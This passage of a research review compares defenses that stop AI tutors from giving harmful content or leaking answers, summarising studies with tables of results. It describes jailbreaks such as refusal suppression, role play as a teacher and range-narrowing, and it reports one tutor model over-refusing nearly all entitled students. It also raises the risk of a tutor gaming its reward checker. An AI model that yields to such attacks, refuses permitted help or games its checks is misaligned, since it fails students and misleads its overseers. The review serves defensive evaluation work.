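MetaDefense was safer when the data contained harmful examples, but the framework kept the model's accuracy. The accuracy gap was much larger on other tasks. A model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative was 95.1% accurate with the framework and 52.9% accurate with MetaDefense, which is barely better than guessing.

Jiang and Pan's own tests showed almost no such loss. Llama 2 averaged 64.8% with either MetaDefense or ordinary safety training. The order of training may explain the conflict. Jiang and Pan apply MetaDefense before the customer fine-tunes the model, while Yi and colleagues describe it as a method for use afterwards. If Yi and colleagues also applied it afterwards, the extra training could have overwritten the skill learned in fine-tuning.

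The framework's 1.7% seems the most relevant result for a school with harmless lesson data, but it gives little evidence about whether the framework can protect a model that starts out safe. The original Qwen3-8B already answered 37.6% of the plain requests, so this fine-tuning had not weakened its refusals. The framework improved a model that was already unsafe, which is still useful.

The fine-tuning tasks were news topics, film reviews and arithmetic problems, so neither paper shows what happens to a tutor's hints. The papers also did not adapt their attacks to the defence. For example, an attacker with the weights could optimise a prompt to lower $p_{\text{refuse}}$ as well as to obtain an answer.

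### Letting code decide whether to teach or answer

A request for the answer to an algebra exercise is harmless by most of these standards, so a harm classifier should let it through. The SHAPE benchmark permits a direct answer only when the student has mastered every concept the question needs, and Zhao, Yu and colleagues built a separate pipeline to decide when that is the case.

A model first splits a student's question into one to six steps and matches each step to a concept. Ordinary code then removes the concepts the student has mastered. If none remain, a model writes the answer. Otherwise, a model with tutoring instructions asks about one of the remaining concepts. A student can't change the code's rules with a persuasive message, but can still influence the models that run before and after it, because both receive the whole message, including any jailbreak.

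The table shows how often each tutor withheld the answer from students with a knowledge gap, under whichever jailbreak worked better, refusal suppression or role play.

| Model | Tutoring prompt only | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1.4% |

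The pipeline also reduced over-refusal. When there was no attack, every model answered all the students who were entitled to an answer, including Qwen3-80B, which had previously refused nearly all of them. Average token use rose modestly, from 943 to 1,135 per exchange.

The design's main weakness is that the pipeline never inspects the reply, so a correct decision by the code has no effect if the tutoring model ignores it. The smaller Qwen models show this. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B with the pipeline withheld the answer from 86.6% of students with a gap, so the code usually chose correctly. Under attack, either the first model matched the wrong concepts or the tutoring model gave the answer anyway. Zhao, Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' poor ability to follow instructions.

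Mistakes in the first step can also let answers through without any attack. If the model overlooks the one concept a student lacks, the code finds no gap. This may be why no model with the pipeline withheld more than 93.7% of the answers it should have, even from students who used no jailbreak.

The tests again gave the tutor an exact record of what each student knew. Suppose a question needs eight concepts, and a real tutor's record is right about each one 95% of the time, independently. A student who has mastered all eight would get a direct answer only $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of the time. If the record wrongly showed concepts as mastered, the tutor would give answers to students who still need teaching. A student could also corrupt the record by getting another chatbot to do the exercises.

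### Checking replies before release

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, from August 2026, proposes checking each reply before the student sees it, which could catch a tutor that ignores its instructions. The platform first sets one of five levels of help, from asking for the student's next step to giving a full worked answer. A full answer is allowed only if an instructor, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy permits it for that problem. A model then drafts a reply, and a set of rules checks it for forbidden numbers, equations and key operations. In a stricter mode, a second model also reads the whole conversation and the reference solution. If the draft fails a check, the student gets a prewritten message.

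The paper tested 599 tutoring prompts. Three models judged whether each reply leaked too much, and also scored its helpfulness from 1 to 2.

| Tutor | Replies replaced | Leaks flagged by most judges | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no check | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict check | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt, no check | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |
| Scaffolding templates only | – | 0 | 1.37 |

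The strict check removed every flagged leak by replacing 97% of the replies, which made the tutor less helpful than templates alone. Without a check, Gemini 2.5 leaked far less than Gemini 3.5 and was almost as helpful. The cause is unclear because the prompts differed as well as the models, but a tutor whose drafts seldom leak looks much more useful than one whose drafts often leak and must pass a strict check.

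A second test, with its analysis fixed in advance, used 480 attack conversations about 40 new problems. The number of conversations with a leak fell from 42 to 8, and the system replaced 336 of 800 replies. In four of those eight conversations, the student had narrowed down the answer by asking about smaller and smaller ranges. In a separate test, the permission system rejected all 20 students who merely claimed to be entitled to the answer, so it would help against role play in which the student pretends to be a teacher.

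These counts probably understate the leakage. Three people rated a sample of conversations, and at least two of them saw a leak in 32 of 117 unchecked cases and 16 of 119 checked ones. The model judges caught only about 10% of those leaks. The rules also missed leaks when the encoding changed. After the author had tuned them to classify one set of 200 cases perfectly, they caught none of the leaks in a new set that used different encodings, while the second model caught 83%.

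Screening the student's message instead of the reply involves a similar trade-off. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested filters for a programming tutor on 369 invented attacks and 111 honest questions. Hand-written rules and format checks took 2.5 milliseconds and blocked no honest questions, but missed 46% of the attacks. NeMo Guardrails, a general-purpose system, missed no attacks, but took about 1.5 seconds and blocked 16% of the honest questions.

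### Answers spread over several conversations

A student can also start a new conversation after each hint, or ask for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, propose a ledger that records what the tutor has already shown each student. Let $D$ be the results it has revealed and $M$ the types of step it has demonstrated. The student can then work out the smallest set $C$ that satisfies

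$$C=D\cup\{v:\ t(v)\in M\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Pred}(v)\subseteq C\}$$

where $t(v)$ is the type of step $v$, and $\mathrm{Pred}(v)$ is the set of steps it depends on. The ledger blocks a reply if $C$ would include the final answer, or more than half of the steps the student hasn't yet done alone.

In one example, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The four results are 162, 82, 244 and 1,708. A worked solution for a different bus contains none of these numbers, but it shows how to do the multiplications and the addition, so $C$ includes all four.

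On such renumbered problems, checks on single replies or single conversations left the leak rate unchanged at 58% for one small tutor model and 100% for another. The ledger reduced these rates to 8% and 18%. When the student instead asked for one step per conversation, the ledger did no better than a check that kept no record between conversations.

It is debatable whether a renumbered solution is a leak. Worked examples are a normal way to teach, and *Auditable Release Control* treats them as a permitted form of help. Muttineni and colleagues report that honest students still finished 98% of problems, but these students were scripted to ask only for hints and single steps. The test therefore didn't measure how much the protection would hinder a student who wanted to study an example first.

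### Combining protection with training

Each design covers a different part of the problem.

| Design | Threat it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage framework | Harmful requests, including jailbreaks and after fine-tuning | Answer leakage, adaptive attacks |
| MetaDefense | Harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning | Answer leakage, possible loss of the new skill |
| SHAPE's pipeline | Answers to students who aren't ready for them | Harmful requests, wrong records, models that ignore the decision |
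| Release checks | Leaks in a drafted reply | Subtle hints, loss of useful replies |
| Ledger | Leaks across conversations | Second accounts, other chatbots |

A combined tutor would have to check for harm before it considered what the student knows, since even a student who has mastered chemistry shouldn't get instructions for making a poison. Code could then decide whether the tutor should teach or give the answer, and a final check could confirm that the draft follows that decision before the student sees it. Each of these layers could wrongly block some messages, and those errors would add up.

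Training the tutor affects most of the layers of defense. The framework's classifiers and edited layer depend on the model's activations, so a developer would need to retest them after every round of training and probably refit them. MetaDefense's training should come before training on the tutoring data, as designed. The tutoring data should include examples in which students who have mastered the material get direct answers, or the model may learn to withhold answers even when the code allows them.

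Zhao, Yu and colleagues suggest turning their definitions into rewards for reinforcement learning. Verdicts from a release check could also serve as a reward, teaching the tutor to write drafts that don't need replacing. But a tutor rewarded by one checker could learn to leak in ways that checker misses, so the developer would need a different checker for testing, along with human raters and new attacks on the complete system. Honest students should also take part in the test and then sit an exam without the tutor, because none of these studies measured whether students still learned from the protected tutors.
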